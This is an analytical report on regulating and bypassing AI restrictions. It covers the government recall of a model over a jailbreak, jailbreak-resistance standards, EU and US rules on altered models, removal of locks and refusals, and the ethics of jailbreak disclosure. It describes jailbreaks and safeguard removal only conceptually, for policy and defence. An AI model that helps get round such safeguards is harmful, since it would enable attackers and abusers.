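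The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the remaining answers are too vague to help an attacker. Fable's users also get more false alarms during ordinary programming. When a request triggers the classifier, the user gets a notice and an answer from the older Opus 4.8. The government recalled the model while it had the old safeguards, but Anthropic reports that the government's own researchers at CAISI called both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

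Relations then improved. In September, Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic", as Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported.

### Did the government have the power?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Lutnick cited two legal grounds: a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence users in particular countries.

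Export controls are hard to apply to Fable because its users receive answers, not the model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as outside export control when no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. The rule on military intelligence also names specific countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered foreigners from every country.

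The government's best reply is that giving a foreign company access to a model may amount to exporting it if the company can train a copy on the model's answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude the finished programs that computers run, even though people can sometimes reconstruct source code from them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and considers the legal authority plausible.

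Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The controls were lifted a week later, which left little practical reason for a ruling, so the limits of the power remain uncertain.

The order is also hard to reconcile with the executive order President Trump had issued ten days earlier, on 2 June, which rejected mandatory licensing of new AI models. That order asked officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, as described in Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Developers may not feel free to decline after seeing the government switch off a competitor's model.

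### Three standards a regulator could set

A regulator could require restrictions that nobody can bypass. The best argument for this rule applies to enormous, irreversible harm. If one successful jailbreak could help someone cause such harm, a low failure rate offers little protection when millions of people can try. The rule is also simple to state, and it puts the burden of proof on the company that profits from the release.

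No test can prove that a model has no bypass. If testers make n independent attempts and all fail, they can be 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 3/n. After 3,000 failed attempts, that limit is one in a thousand. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and an attack the testers never thought of could work every time. Requiring proof that no bypass exists therefore amounts to prohibiting the release of general-purpose models, and a regulator who sets that requirement would be more honest to call it a prohibition.

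A stated level of resistance, shown by testing, gives developers a target they can reach. Its best justification is that it compares a model with the alternatives. Anthropic published a draft scale for this purpose in July 2026. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools that already exist?
- For how many different attacks does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn the result into a real attack?
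- How easily can someone find or obtain the technique?

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if it seems too low but can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new gets level 0 whatever its other scores. For example, getting a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody knew about it, but scores 0 now that every scanner detects it. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's finding would also score 0.

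Comparing jailbreaks with existing tools could gradually weaken the standard. When one developer releases a model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of other developers' models count as less serious on this scale, because attackers already have the abilities those jailbreaks would give them. A regulator should therefore also set some absolute limits. The company under investigation should not do the scoring either. Anthropic wrote this draft weeks after its own model had failed a test.

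The third possible standard limits who gets access. The best argument for it is that it still works when safeguards fail. If only 100 vetted hospitals and power companies can use a model, a new jailbreak matters less, since few of them would want to use it for an attack. Defenders also keep the model's full ability, which they would lose under a strict classifier. Lutnick's list of approved Mythos users worked this way.

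However, somebody has to choose the names. A small security firm or a hospital abroad may need the tool as much as a large American company does, but have nobody in Washington to ask for it. Nationality is an especially poor test because it excludes trustworthy allies and admits domestic criminals. A company can switch off a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did, so export controls can work without the physical chokepoints that the R Street Institute argues they need. The institute's argument does hold for published weights, because nobody can take those back.

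The most sensible default for a hosted model is to require tests showing that its safeguards resist attempts to bypass them. Regulators would limit access only to the few abilities that would still be too dangerous with the best available safeguards. The Fable dispute ended in roughly this arrangement, but the process was flawed because Anthropic learned what would satisfy the government only by negotiating while its product was offline.

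### Who becomes the provider in the European Union?

European law deals more directly with someone who alters another company's system. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer and has lighter duties, including following the provider's instructions.

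The strictest ordinary rules apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in products that need an outside safety check, as most diagnostic software does. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing any of the following:

- putting their own name or trademark on it;
- substantially modifying it, if it remains high-risk;
- changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

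A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the assessment made before sale, and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the intended purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. The intended purpose includes the conditions of use in the provider's instructions. If the instructions for a tumour-detection system specify one scanner, using the system to read images from another is outside its intended purpose, even though the task is still finding tumours.

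The table applies these rules to the hospital example.

| What happens | Who is the provider? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital disguises scans from a second scanner | Probably still the company | The model has not changed, but the hospital has broken its duty to follow the instructions |
| The hospital retrains its licensed copy | The hospital | It has made an unplanned change that affects accuracy and extends the purpose |
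| The clinic unlocks a leaked copy | The clinic | It has made the same kind of change and put the result into use |

The disguised scans are the hardest case. A court could treat the software that disguises them as a new part of the system, in which case the hospital would have substantially modified the system.

A hospital that becomes a provider must document the altered system, manage its risks, test its accuracy and have it assessed again. EU medical device law similarly places the manufacturer's duties on whoever changes a device's intended purpose or modifies it in a way that may affect compliance. A hospital can avoid some of those duties for devices it makes and uses internally, but it must, among other conditions, show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

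The company stops being the provider of the altered copy, but it must normally give the new provider information and technical access, subject to trade secret protection. In the hospital example, a customer that removed the company's lock could, oddly, ask the company to help make the unlocked model compliant.

The company can still be responsible for failing to prepare for the alteration. Providers of high-risk systems must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and make their systems resistant to outsiders who try to alter them by exploiting weaknesses. If most of its customers own two scanners, the company should expect some of them to try the model on both.

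An injured patient may also want compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into use, is liable for its defects as a manufacturer would be. The original company is also liable if a defect it was responsible for contributed to the injury. The patient might therefore sue both the clinic and the company, arguing that the company's weak security was a defect.

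### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

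Lock removal will almost never reach that level. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter and each token of text. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

original training = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Someone who removes the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 1/500,000 of the threshold.

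If the modifier can't find out how much computation the original model took, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of a fixed figure, which is 10²⁵ operations for models the Act treats as posing systemic risk and 10²³ for others. The lock-removal example would still fall far below either limit.

The threshold spares thousands of small developers from paperwork meant for large ones, and computation is easy to measure. But the amount of computation used to change a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. Someone who removes every safeguard using little computation takes on no duties as a model provider, while someone who uses much more to teach the model Finnish could. Regulators can still act under the rules on high-risk systems if the modifier turns the model into, for example, a tool for screening job applicants. The original developer also keeps its duties. If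 its model poses systemic risk, it has to assess and reduce that risk, and a developer that publishes weights should expect people to alter them.

The Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The law sets out this power in advance, and the Commission can first open a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments. This is closer to what Anthropic asked for in June, when it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a clear process set by statute.

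### When the European duties begin

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and added a new prohibition.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI "nudification" |
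| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The hospital's model is in the last group, so for now the existing medical device rules matter more than the AI Act. That may continue, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

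### Intended use in the United States

American law also regulates medical devices by intended use, but it leaves doctors more freedom. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intended use mainly from what the manufacturer says and does, including its labels and advertising. A manufacturer needs new clearance for a major change in intended use or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But Congress has barred the FDA from interfering when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device on a patient for an unapproved purpose.

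A radiologist who occasionally ran a scan from another machine through the unaltered model might therefore be practising medicine, but a European hospital that did the same would be breaching its duty as a deployer once the Act's rules apply. The radiologist could still face a malpractice claim, and the hospital would still have broken its contract.

The two systems are more alike when the hospital retrains the model. Under FDA rules, someone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use is a remanufacturer and has many of a manufacturer's duties. Licensed practitioners who alter devices only for their own practice are exempt from registration, but a large hospital would be taking a risk if it relied on this exemption for software used on thousands of patients. A company that sold the unlocked model to other hospitals could not use the exemption.

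Both systems let an owner plan for changes. The FDA can approve a plan that describes future modifications and how the manufacturer will test them, and the European definition of a substantial modification excludes changes covered by the original assessment. The company could use these rules to offer a tested procedure for adding a second scanner. That would remove the hospital's best reason for breaking the lock, and patients would get a model that had been tested on the new scanner.

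### Banning the use instead of protecting the lock

The EU's ban on nudification began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers AI that makes sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The ban is one of the AI Act's prohibitions, and companies that breach them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

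The prohibition concerns what the system produces, so it covers a business that offers a nudification app whether the business removed the restrictions from someone else's generator, trained its own or started from a model that never had safeguards. In a case about digital locks, by contrast, a prosecutor would have to show that the image generator had an effective restriction and that the defendant broke it. The ban also applies regardless of the compute threshold, so it can cover a variant that someone made in an afternoon on a home computer.

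This approach suits the harm well, because the person depicted suffers in the same way however the image was made. It also does not apply to a researcher who removes a safeguard to study it and never makes such images.

The ban has less effect on individuals. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from a deployer's obligations, so a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate falls under national criminal law instead. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalise the sharing of manipulated intimate images by June 2027. Regulators will also struggle to reach offenders who trade altered models on hidden forums. They can more easily reach app stores, payment companies and businesses that advertise openly.

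### US bills on distillation

American legislators have concentrated on foreign companies that copy models. H.R. 8283, a House bill, would have the government identify foreign actors that extract the abilities of closed American models and would expose those actors to sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it has become law by then.

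Sanctions could reach a company that ignores an American court, and the developer would not have to prove copyright in its weights. But sanctions depend on identifying the culprit correctly, which is hard when the extraction is spread across thousands of accounts. If improper extraction were defined as any use of a model's answers for training, sanctions could apply to a foreign university that had used a few thousand answers in an experiment. A better definition would require both deception, such as false identities, and large-scale copying.

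Another proposal would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, write guidance on distillation. The guidance could help smaller developers, who can't afford a team to study suspicious traffic, and courts might later use it to judge whether a company had taken reasonable steps to protect a trade secret. NIST could also tell developers how to avoid harming honest customers. The guidance wouldn't create new offences or penalties.

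Neither proposal would do much about the hospital. It is a domestic customer that wants better readings from a model it already has, and it doesn't need to copy anything.

### May a regulator count a lock as compliance?

A regulator may count a lock as one way of reducing a risk, but should not accept it as proof that the risk is under control. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU have to reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design, then deal with what remains through safeguards, information and training. A lock can contribute to this, but the company would still have to show that the model is accurate on the licensed scanner and explain what happens if someone removes the lock.

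An ordinary domain lock is a poor safety measure because it gives wrong answers without warning. For a medical model, a regulator should require a visible refusal, even if a determined attacker could remove it more easily than a hidden lock.

The regulator also has to count the errors the lock causes. Suppose the licensed hospital reads 20,000 scans a year and the lock lowers its accuracy by one percentage point, causing 200 more wrong readings. Suppose also that a clinic using an unlocked copy would make 400 extra wrong readings. If the lock has a 25% chance of stopping the clinic, it prevents 100 errors on average and causes 200. It would need a better than 50% chance of stopping the clinic to prevent more errors than it causes. The company might still want the lock to protect its fees, but that is not a reason for a safety regulator to credit the lock.

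Before giving a lock any weight, the regulator should ask the owner for:

- a statement of which risk the lock reduces, for whom, and against which kinds of access;
- results from independent testers, using an acceptance test like the one described earlier, with the failed and successful attacks both reported;
- accuracy on authorised data with and without the lock, for different groups of patients;
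- evidence of what users see when the lock acts;
- an estimate of the harm that would follow if the lock failed completely;
- a plan for reporting new attacks, warning customers and retesting after updates.

Regulators should base how strong the other evidence must be on the estimated harm if the safeguards failed completely. If failure would mainly cost the company licence fees, the regulator can let the company decide how strong to make the safeguards. If it would let people make sexual images of children, good test results aren't enough to justify releasing the weights, since attackers can keep trying after the tests have ended. The regulator should then require hosting or refuse the release.

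## When is it justified to remove a restriction or publish how it fails?

Whether removing a restriction is morally justified depends mostly on whom the restriction protects and whether the person removing it promised to leave it alone. Legality is a separate question. A hospital can break its contract by unlocking a model without hurting anyone. Someone who unlocks an image generator to make fake nude images of a neighbour does harm, whether or not any law on digital locks applies.

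### Reasons to respect a restriction

The company in the hospital example has a claim to a fair return on what it spent, but not to all the money anyone could gain from the model. If it spent $2 million and has earned $20 million, one unpaid use will hardly discourage it from building another model.

The hospital has a further reason to respect the lock, because it promised to use one scanner and the company set its price on that basis. The promise would bind less if the company had hidden something important, such as the lock's effect on noisy scans. Restrictions added after the sale also bind less. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) discusses licences that let developers share code now and restrict it later as circumstances change. With such a licence, a developer could forbid a dangerous use that nobody had foreseen. But if the company used one to start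 charging for a second scanner, a hospital that had already built its service around the model could fairly complain.

The clinic across town promised nothing, but its use of the model can still be unfair to paying customers. Suppose the model costs $500,000 a year to maintain, and ten hospitals each pay $50,000 of it. If the clinic paid an equal share, each hospital's bill could fall to about $45,500. The complaint is much weaker if the clinic could never have paid, since its use then costs the hospitals nothing.

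Consent is harder to apply. Patients whose scans trained the model may have agreed only to cancer research. They have little reason to object if an unlocked copy finds the same tumours on another machine, but good reason to object if somebody adapts the model to screen insurance applicants. People whose images are used to train a model have a claim of their own, regardless of what the company and its customers agreed.

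The strongest reason to leave a restriction in place is that removing it would hurt someone. One way to test whether a restriction protects anyone besides the model's owner is to ask whether any objection to removing it would remain if the owner had received every fee it could ask for. If none would, the restriction protects only revenue. The owner can waive those fees, and its claim to them weakens if it abandons the product. But a woman whose face someone wants to put in a sexual image has her own claim, which the owner can't waive and which survives if the company closes.

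Many locks protect both commercial interests and safety, so owners are tempted to describe a commercial lock as a safety measure. They may do this even with a domain lock that makes a model give wrong diagnoses without warning.

### What may a buyer do with a locked product?

People who buy a product usually expect to decide how to use it. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Freedom for Hacking!!1* (2026) calls this "digital autonomy" and complains that American law on digital locks restricts it. The group has won exemptions that let people unlock televisions and routers, and applied in August to renew them. Its argument is strong for a television, because the buyer takes the risk, but weaker for a diagnostic model, because a hospital's control over its equipment doesn't entitle it to take risks with its patients.

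A lock can also stop products from working together. Some 3D printers have digital locks that block printing materials from other suppliers, and a US exemption lets people break those locks. According to Weinberg's *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (2026), nobody opposed the exemption's renewal this year. A domain lock could limit competition in the same way if a scanner manufacturer owned the model and blocked its use with other makes of scanner.

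The broader criticism is that US law can punish someone for breaking a lock even when the use that follows is legal. Weinberg, in *Unbalanced Interests*, counted 96 participants and more than 1,000 pages of submissions in the 2024 round of exemptions, much of it unpaid work by charities, academics and law students. One exemption, for players whose physical disabilities require different game controllers, apparently lapsed because nobody applied to renew it. Over the period studied, owners filed 34 lawsuits that included a claim for breaking a lock. Only 12 were closely related to the law's purpose, and all 12 also alleged ordinary copyright infringement. Weinberg suggests abolishing the ban or limiting it to cases where infringement follows.

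Owners can reply that lawsuits are a poor measure of a law that works by deterrence. Eight of those 12 cases ended in confidential settlements, so the extra claim may have given the owners leverage. Reed reports in *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI* that media and entertainment companies opposed an exemption for AI research because they feared it would encourage piracy, and complained that its supporters had not identified which locks were blocking the research.

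These replies justify careful drafting, but they don't justify outlawing a harmless and otherwise lawful use just because it requires bypassing a lock. Weinberg's reform would suit locks that protect revenue, but it would do little for the neighbour in the sexual image, because the person who made the image may not have infringed anyone's copyright.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Some developers rely only on users' promise to follow a behavioural-use licence, which lets people download and change a model but forbids certain uses, such as harassment or writing malware. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Of the almost 650,000 that had a licence, about 12% had behavioural-use terms and about 62% had ordinary open-source licences.

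Open-source developers object that these terms contradict a basic freedom of free software, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The objection matters in practice because a clause that bans breaking the law could forbid a journalist from using a model to write criticism that her government has outlawed. Such bans are among the most popular clauses in a licence generator that McDuff and colleagues studied.

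The licences are also hard to combine with existing software. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), which argues for them, accepts that nobody can add such terms to code released under version 3 of the GPL, a common open-source licence that requires people to pass on the freedoms they received. Companies' lawyers have to review each set of restrictions before engineers can use the code.

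Supporters answer that developers worried about misuse need an option between releasing a model without conditions and keeping it private. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) finds that the restrictions overlap considerably and recommends standard wording. It also notes that a developer can restrict a model and still release the source code under an open licence.

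The critics are right that a vague licence clause lets a developer judge strangers' purposes. But the freedom to run a program for any purpose does not justify using it to harm others. Precise clauses against serious harm to other people are therefore easier to defend than general ones about lawful or ethical conduct. They add little to the moral case against misuse, since cheating pensioners is wrong whatever the licence says, but they give the developer grounds to act against it.

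The developer first has to discover the breach. McDuff and colleagues say tools for checking whether users obey these licences are severely lacking, and warn that frustrated developers may start to cripple their models' performance in certain domains instead. That would replace licence terms with something like a domain lock, which cannot detect a user's purpose. For example, a licence for a model that identifies bacterial diseases might forbid doctors to rely on it alone, but a lock in the weights could not detect whether a doctor had also ordered a laboratory test.

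### A clinic with a new scanner

Suppose a clinic has paid for the tumour model, and the scanner named in its licence wears out. The replacement is a different make, so the lock spoils the readings. The clinic reads no more scans than before, and the company loses at most a fee for the change. If the clinic were still using the old scanner as well, it might be reading twice as many scans for one fee, and the company's claim would be much stronger.

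The clinic should first ask the company for a version that works with the new machine. If the company offers one at a reasonable price, the clinic should keep its promise and pay. If the company has closed, or charges the full price of a new licence for a routine replacement, the clinic has a good moral case for removing the lock.

In 2026 a US federal appeals court accepted a related argument about repair. It ruled that using copyrighted programs and data to repair medical devices is fair use, rejecting a challenge by two industry groups, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* reported. The ruling may not cover adapting a model to a new scanner, but the moral reasons for allowing it are similar, because in both cases a customer wants to keep using something it has paid for.

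The clinic's patients never agreed to let an altered model read their scans, and a small clinic may be unable to show that the model is safe. If it tests the model on 50 scans with known tumours and the model misses five, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 22%. Until the clinic can narrow that range, perhaps by pooling scans with other hospitals, it should use the model only alongside a full reading by a radiologist. It would also have to meet the regulator's requirements for an altered device.

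### An auditor looking for bias

An auditor suspects that the model misses more tumours in women than in men. The licensed hospital treats mostly men, so the auditor obtains scans from a women's hospital that uses a different scanner. The locked model may give nearly all of these scans the same label, in which case the test would measure the effect of the lock rather than bias in the underlying model.

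Removing the lock may change which patients the model gets wrong. The auditor can check for this by running the locked and unlocked copies on the licensed hospital's scans. If the unlocked copy's errors on those scans are similar to the locked copy's, for both men and women, the removal probably hasn't created the bias. A better solution is for the company to lend the auditor a copy that it never locked.

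The auditor can check for one kind of bias without removing the lock. The lock might misclassify unusual patients at the licensed hospital, such as those with metal implants, as patients from another domain. Testing the locked model on those patients would show whether it fails on them.

If the company refuses to help, the auditor has strong reasons to remove the restriction anyway. The company loses no sale, nobody receives treatment based on the altered copy, and the audit benefits the people a biased model would harm. An owner who could veto audits could also hide faults. The auditor should keep the copy on a secure machine, use it only for the test and delete it afterwards. An auditor who obtained the model by promising not to alter it has less freedom, and should normally publish the company's refusal before considering breaking that promise.

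Legal protection for independent AI testing is uncertain. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that tests for discrimination or synthetic intimate images may not count as security research, which has clearer protection. Cohen's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* warns that this uncertainty may deter such testing. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Copyright Office refused an exemption in 2024, although the NTIA would have supported one similar to the exemption for security research.

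### A rival avoiding fees

The case for respecting a lock that protects only revenue is clearest when a rival company unlocks a leaked copy of the model and sells readings for $10,000 a year, a fifth of the original price. The rival can charge so little because it paid nothing to develop the model. It takes customers from the company whose work it is selling, and if everyone could do the same, few companies would pay to develop the next model.

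The rival might answer that $50,000 is too much and that patients at poor hospitals now get readings they would otherwise lack. High prices are a problem, but they are a better reason for public funding, discounts or action by competition authorities than for letting the rival profit. A charity that gave readings to hospitals that could not get them otherwise would have a stronger argument, if it had tested the model on those hospitals' scanners.

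A rival scanner maker that only wants its machines to work with the model is in a different position. It might study the lock to learn why the model rejects its images, then build a converter for hospitals whose licences allow any scanner. The company that licenses the model still collects its fees, and hospitals gain a choice of equipment. This resembles the case of printing materials from other suppliers.

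### Someone removing a block on sexual images

An artist might download an image generator and remove its block on nudity to make pictures of imaginary adults. If the artist works alone and keeps the altered model private, this may break a licence but is unlikely to hurt anyone. The developer's wish to avoid embarrassment is a weak reason to object.

Sharing the model is different, because the artist can't control whom other people depict with it. If the model got about 430 downloads, the average for the variants Hawkins counted, and one downloader in a hundred used it against a real person, sharing it would equip about four abusers. Other artists would gain some convenience, but that doesn't outweigh the risk to the people depicted, and the artist's autonomy doesn't include a right to impose that risk on them.

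Removing a restriction so that a model can make sexual images of children, or of real adults without their consent, is never justified. Paying the developer would not change this. The existence of other unrestricted models would not justify it either, since each new image harms the person in it.

A researcher may have good reason to test whether a model's block on nude images works. The test should use requests for images of imaginary adults, never of identifiable people or children. If safety requires testing the worst material, the researcher should leave that to a body with legal authority to do it.

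### Publishing how a lock fails

Researchers who defeat domain locks publish their methods, sometimes with working code, which warns owners but also helps attackers. Before Hong, Shen and Liu published their attack in 2024, a company could have concluded from earlier tests that its lock would hold, and an archive might have supplied scans because of that lock. The 2024 paper showed that this conclusion was wrong and suggested a partial repair, but it also described how a licensed hospital could remove the lock.

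Publishing the paper was clearly the better choice in that case, because nobody has documented a commercial product with a domain lock. Attackers therefore gained few targets, and companies learned about the weakness before their customers and suppliers depended on the lock. That judgement could change if hospitals or image services started to rely on such locks.

Publishing an unlocked model is much harder to justify than publishing a method for unlocking one. Someone who reads about the method still has to find suitable data, run the attack and check the result, whereas someone who wants the unlocked model only has to download it.

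### Why waiting for a repair often fails

When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, the developer writes a patch and most people install it, because the flaw exposes them to theft. A flawed restriction in released model weights is harder to fix. The developer can't change the copies that other people hold, and a clinic that wants to remove the restriction has good reason to keep the flawed version. People also fine-tune published models and share the results, so *Policy Pulse* (2026) argues that guidance on reporting flaws must take account of versions outside the developer's control.

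A fix can be harder to design for an AI model than for conventional software. CSET explains that data shapes a trained model more than a programmer's logic does, so a weakness can be hard to identify precisely but easy to exploit.

Telling the owner first is still worthwhile. Suppose ten hospitals hold the company's model, five more will receive it within three months, and a researcher agrees to wait 90 days before publishing. The company can strengthen the lock in the five new copies, or host the model for those hospitals instead. It can also warn the archive and ask the first ten hospitals to exchange their copies. Any old copy that someone keeps will remain weak, however long the researcher waits.

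Waiting also carries risks. If someone else has a 5% chance of finding the same weakness in any month, the chance is about 14% after three months and 46% after a year. AI may raise those odds. Melissa Hathaway warns, in an abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), that the most advanced models can now find exploitable software flaws at unprecedented speed and scale. Other companies may also adopt the same weak safeguard during a long delay.

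If a lock protects only revenue, a short, fixed delay before publication is enough. The researcher can then publish the method and code so that owners can test their own models. The owner of the locked model shouldn't be able to extend the delay indefinitely by failing to fix the flaw.

Researchers should be more cautious about publishing details when a restriction blocks dangerous or abusive material. They can report how often the block failed, and what access and data the attack needed, without publishing code or exact prompts, so the public knows not to rely on the block. Leaving out the code and prompts makes the claim harder to check, and the model's owner could dismiss it as exaggerated, so independent testers should receive the full method. If the model's weights have been released, the working details may need to stay private for years because no repair will make those details harmless.

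Researchers need to be legally allowed to share their methods as well as their results. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023), the original petition for an exemption to study AI bias would have covered sharing both.

### Where can a researcher report a failure?

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% gave researchers no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Coverage of model extraction, which includes copying a model through its answers, was far more common than coverage of jailbreaks (90% against 27%). Companies were therefore more open to reports of threats to their property than to reports that their restrictions had failed.

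A company can also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. Counting the companies with no policy, roughly one in five offered a safe harbour.

The most advanced developers' flaw-reporting programmes differ widely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) compare them in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. The table adds safe harbours from IBM (2025) and HackerOne (2026), which runs such programmes for others.

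| Who offers it | What it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for Fable 5 | Jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking | Open to anyone, unpaid; researchers may publish after agreeing the timing and may tell other developers |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, paid programmes | Jailbreaks that unlock help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The company must accept the researcher, who signs a secrecy agreement |
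| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | At most, ordinary security flaws | Jailbreaks excluded |
| IBM | Good-faith research on security flaws | Researchers must avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve security or safety |
| Companies that adopt HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Good-faith research on AI systems | Only systems that the company owns or controls |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave work on testing AI systems, so they would benefit from better access, but they also describe direct experience. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that reporting programmes are the wrong remedy because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks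 given a few examples.

They want secrecy agreements to cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also propose an independent clearing house that would grade each report against a shared standard, warn every affected developer at once, set a limited delay and publish figures on how quickly developers respond. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process.

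Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have also suggested principles for programmes that reward or accept reports of bypassed safeguards, according to Professional Security.

These proposals work best for hosted models, which the developer can repair. For released weights, the clearing house would have to set an end date that doesn't depend on a fix. It would also need to warn others besides developers, such as hospitals that use the model, archives that supplied data for it and websites that distribute copies.

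### Does breaking a commercial restriction qualify?

Most safe harbours are poorly suited to commercial locks. IBM's policy, for example, covers research on security flaws, and a lock that only makes customers pay for a second scanner is hard to describe as a security measure. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges against good-faith security researchers, but CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that HackerOne's Ilona Cohen doubts this covers all AI research.

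HackerOne's AI safe harbour, announced in January 2026, is broader. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, it covers tests of safety bypasses, unintended outputs and robustness. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. They can't withdraw the protection later simply because they dislike the findings. The published description doesn't mention commercial restrictions. Each company still chooses which systems researchers may test.

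The auditor would have a reasonable claim to this protection if the company had adopted it and included the tumour model, because bias and robustness are proper subjects for a test. A researcher who checked whether the domain lock held could make a similar argument. The rural clinic could not, since it wants to use the unlocked model rather than study it, and the rival has no claim either.

The safe harbour would leave even the auditor exposed in two ways. It covers systems that the company owns or controls, so a copy on a hospital's own computer might not qualify. The company also can't waive the archive's rights. It promises to support researchers if others sue over authorised work, but the archive could still sue.

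A company that sells locked models could close much of this gap by stating that researchers may remove the lock to test it, even when the lock protects only fees. It could require them to keep the unlocked copy secure, not use it for ordinary work, and delete it afterwards. Those conditions would protect the company's income and still let researchers test the lock.
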